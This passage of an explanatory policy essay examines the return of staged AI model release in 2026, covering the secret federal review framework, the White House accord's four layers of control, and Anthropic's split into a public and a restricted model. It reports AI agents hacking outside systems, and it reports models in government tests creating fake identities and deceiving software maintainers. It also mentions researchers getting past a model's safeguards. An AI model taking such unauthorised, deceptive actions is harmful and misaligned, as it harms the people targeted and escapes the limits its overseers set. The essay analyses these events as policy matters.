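The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such requests amount to licensing. Officials had taken Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI knew what could happen to a company that displeased them. The center is persuasive about OpenAI's incentives, but it goes too far in describing the export controls as punishment for refusing a request, because the known trigger was the Amazon researchers' report.

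Politics may still have played a part. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". The order could have been motivated by worry about hacking or by a grudge, and without a published standard outsiders can't tell which.

### A review framework that few people have read

Officials finished designing the voluntary review at the beginning of August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August but gave no details, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

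Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then examine it for up to 30 days in a secure environment that records who uses it, and the company's staff have limited access during that time.

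The limit on staff access relates to a weakness in staged release, which controls who can use a finished model but does little to prevent accidents during development. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model that was being tested. A review that starts when a model is nearly ready for launch would come too late to prevent a similar incident.

People who otherwise disagree about AI have criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement "de facto licensing" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules. In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is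 an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what officials worry about. But that doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret too, because the government could publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal without revealing the test questions.

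Secrecy also helps the companies that got the preview. Stan writes that officials mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, who can't plan for rules they haven't seen. Customers may come to prefer models with the government's approval. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which could hurt their developers if approval becomes a selling point, or help them if seeking it mainly delays releases. Nolan found that even companies working with open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit one.

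Partners who get a model early also gain an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the security companies that launched Project Glasswing with Anthropic, could use Mythos Preview months before most of their smaller competitors. Anthropic has reduced this advantage by admitting more organisations, though it still decides which ones qualify.

### The White House accord

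On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the name used in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign the 2023 White House commitments, are not among the six companies.

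The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff who run the controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems |
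| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all the others and make sure the company fixes the problems |

Suppose a developer has an alarm that should sound when a model under test reaches the internet. Engineers run the alarm, and an internal team tests it by letting a harmless program reach the internet. An outside auditor later repeats the test without warning the engineers. If the alarm fails both times, the board committee has two reports and can ask why nobody repaired it after the first failure.

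The fourth layer may matter most. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who noticed the danger but no one with the authority to make executives listen.

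California and New York dropped the requirement for outside audits from their laws, so the accord goes further than the state laws on this point. But it has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", and the text leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually follow. Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation, but Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

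None of the four layers requires staged release, so a company could comply with the whole accord and still launch a model like Mythos to everyone at once.

### One model in two versions

By late 2026 Anthropic had turned its emergency measure into a regular way of selling models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that take effect when a request looks dangerous. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to security teams and life scientists who pass its checks. Anthropic keeps records of their use for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

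For most purposes the public gives up little. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also show how quickly the general models catch up with the restricted ones:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyberattacks (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
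| Finding known software flaws again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5, a model in Anthropic's ordinary product line, did better on all three tests than the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore now relies only on safeguards to keep the public from using a dangerous ability that its publicly available models already have. Anyone who gets past those safeguards, as the Amazon researchers did in June, may reach something close to Mythos.

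This also changes what "staged" means. OpenAI's 2019 staged release ended with the full model available to everyone. The last stage now divides customers into two groups, and Fable users may never get what Mythos users have unless they pass the checks.

Vetting gets harder as the second group grows. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the best security tools. Suppose each vetted organisation has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the model or letting a criminal borrow its account. The chance of at least one such case is about 5% with Glasswing's first 50 partners and 18% with 200. With 100,000 organisations, Anthropic should expect about 100 cases, so it would have to rely on catching misuse quickly instead of keeping every bad customer out.

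OpenAI appears to divide its models in a similar way. Anthropic's results list GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on simulated cyberattacks, alongside the general GPT-6 Astra. The companies' scores can't be used to rank their models because they come from different tasks. The same page gives no cybersecurity result for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Developers of open-weight models can't make this division, because anyone who downloads the parameters can train the safeguards away.

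### Why staged release came back

Three explanations compete: the models were really dangerous, the government pushed, or companies saw a commercial advantage. Each fits part of the year.

Danger best explains why Anthropic held Mythos back in April, when no government rule required it to. The count of 10,000 flaws comes from Anthropic and its partners, but others have seen alarming behaviour too. In July the British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards turned off and with access to the internet. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and deceiving software maintainers. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

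Danger explains OpenAI's behaviour less well, since OpenAI had intended to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once and changed its plan because the government asked. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercion, although the government gave OpenAI no legal order and the only pressure was the recent example of what had happened to Anthropic.

The commercial explanation has some support. A restricted model attracts attention, as critics of GPT-2 complained in 2019, and it can sell at a high price. Mythos Preview cost $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) it read and $125 for every million it wrote. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, or 68% less. But Anthropic also offered partners up to $100 million in free use and released a public version after nine weeks, which are odd choices for a company trying to profit from scarcity. Commerce better explains why the practice has lasted. A company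 can now be cautious without withholding a finished product, and it gives up little revenue by selling a safeguarded model to everyone and a less restricted one to vetted customers.

In transition studies terms, staged release was much more ready in 2026 than in 2019. Companies now controlled access to most of their leading models, as OpenAI had begun to do with GPT-3. They also had tests of models' hacking ability and experience giving outsiders early access. When a security scare put pressure on the regime, they could adapt their existing arrangements, much as Geels and Schot would expect. The practice had also become easier, which would have helped it spread even without a scare.

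However, staged release had not clearly become a norm. The documented cases of companies holding back a general release in 2026 come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government's review was voluntary, with no stated penalty for ignoring it. The export controls suggest that the government might punish a dangerous launch, but nobody outside the process knows which launches it would consider dangerous.

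Staged release also still depends on what rivals do. In June Anthropic expected other companies to catch up with Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. If one of them publishes an open-weight model of that strength, attackers will be able to download it without passing any vetting and use it to exploit the flaws that defenders haven't fixed by then.
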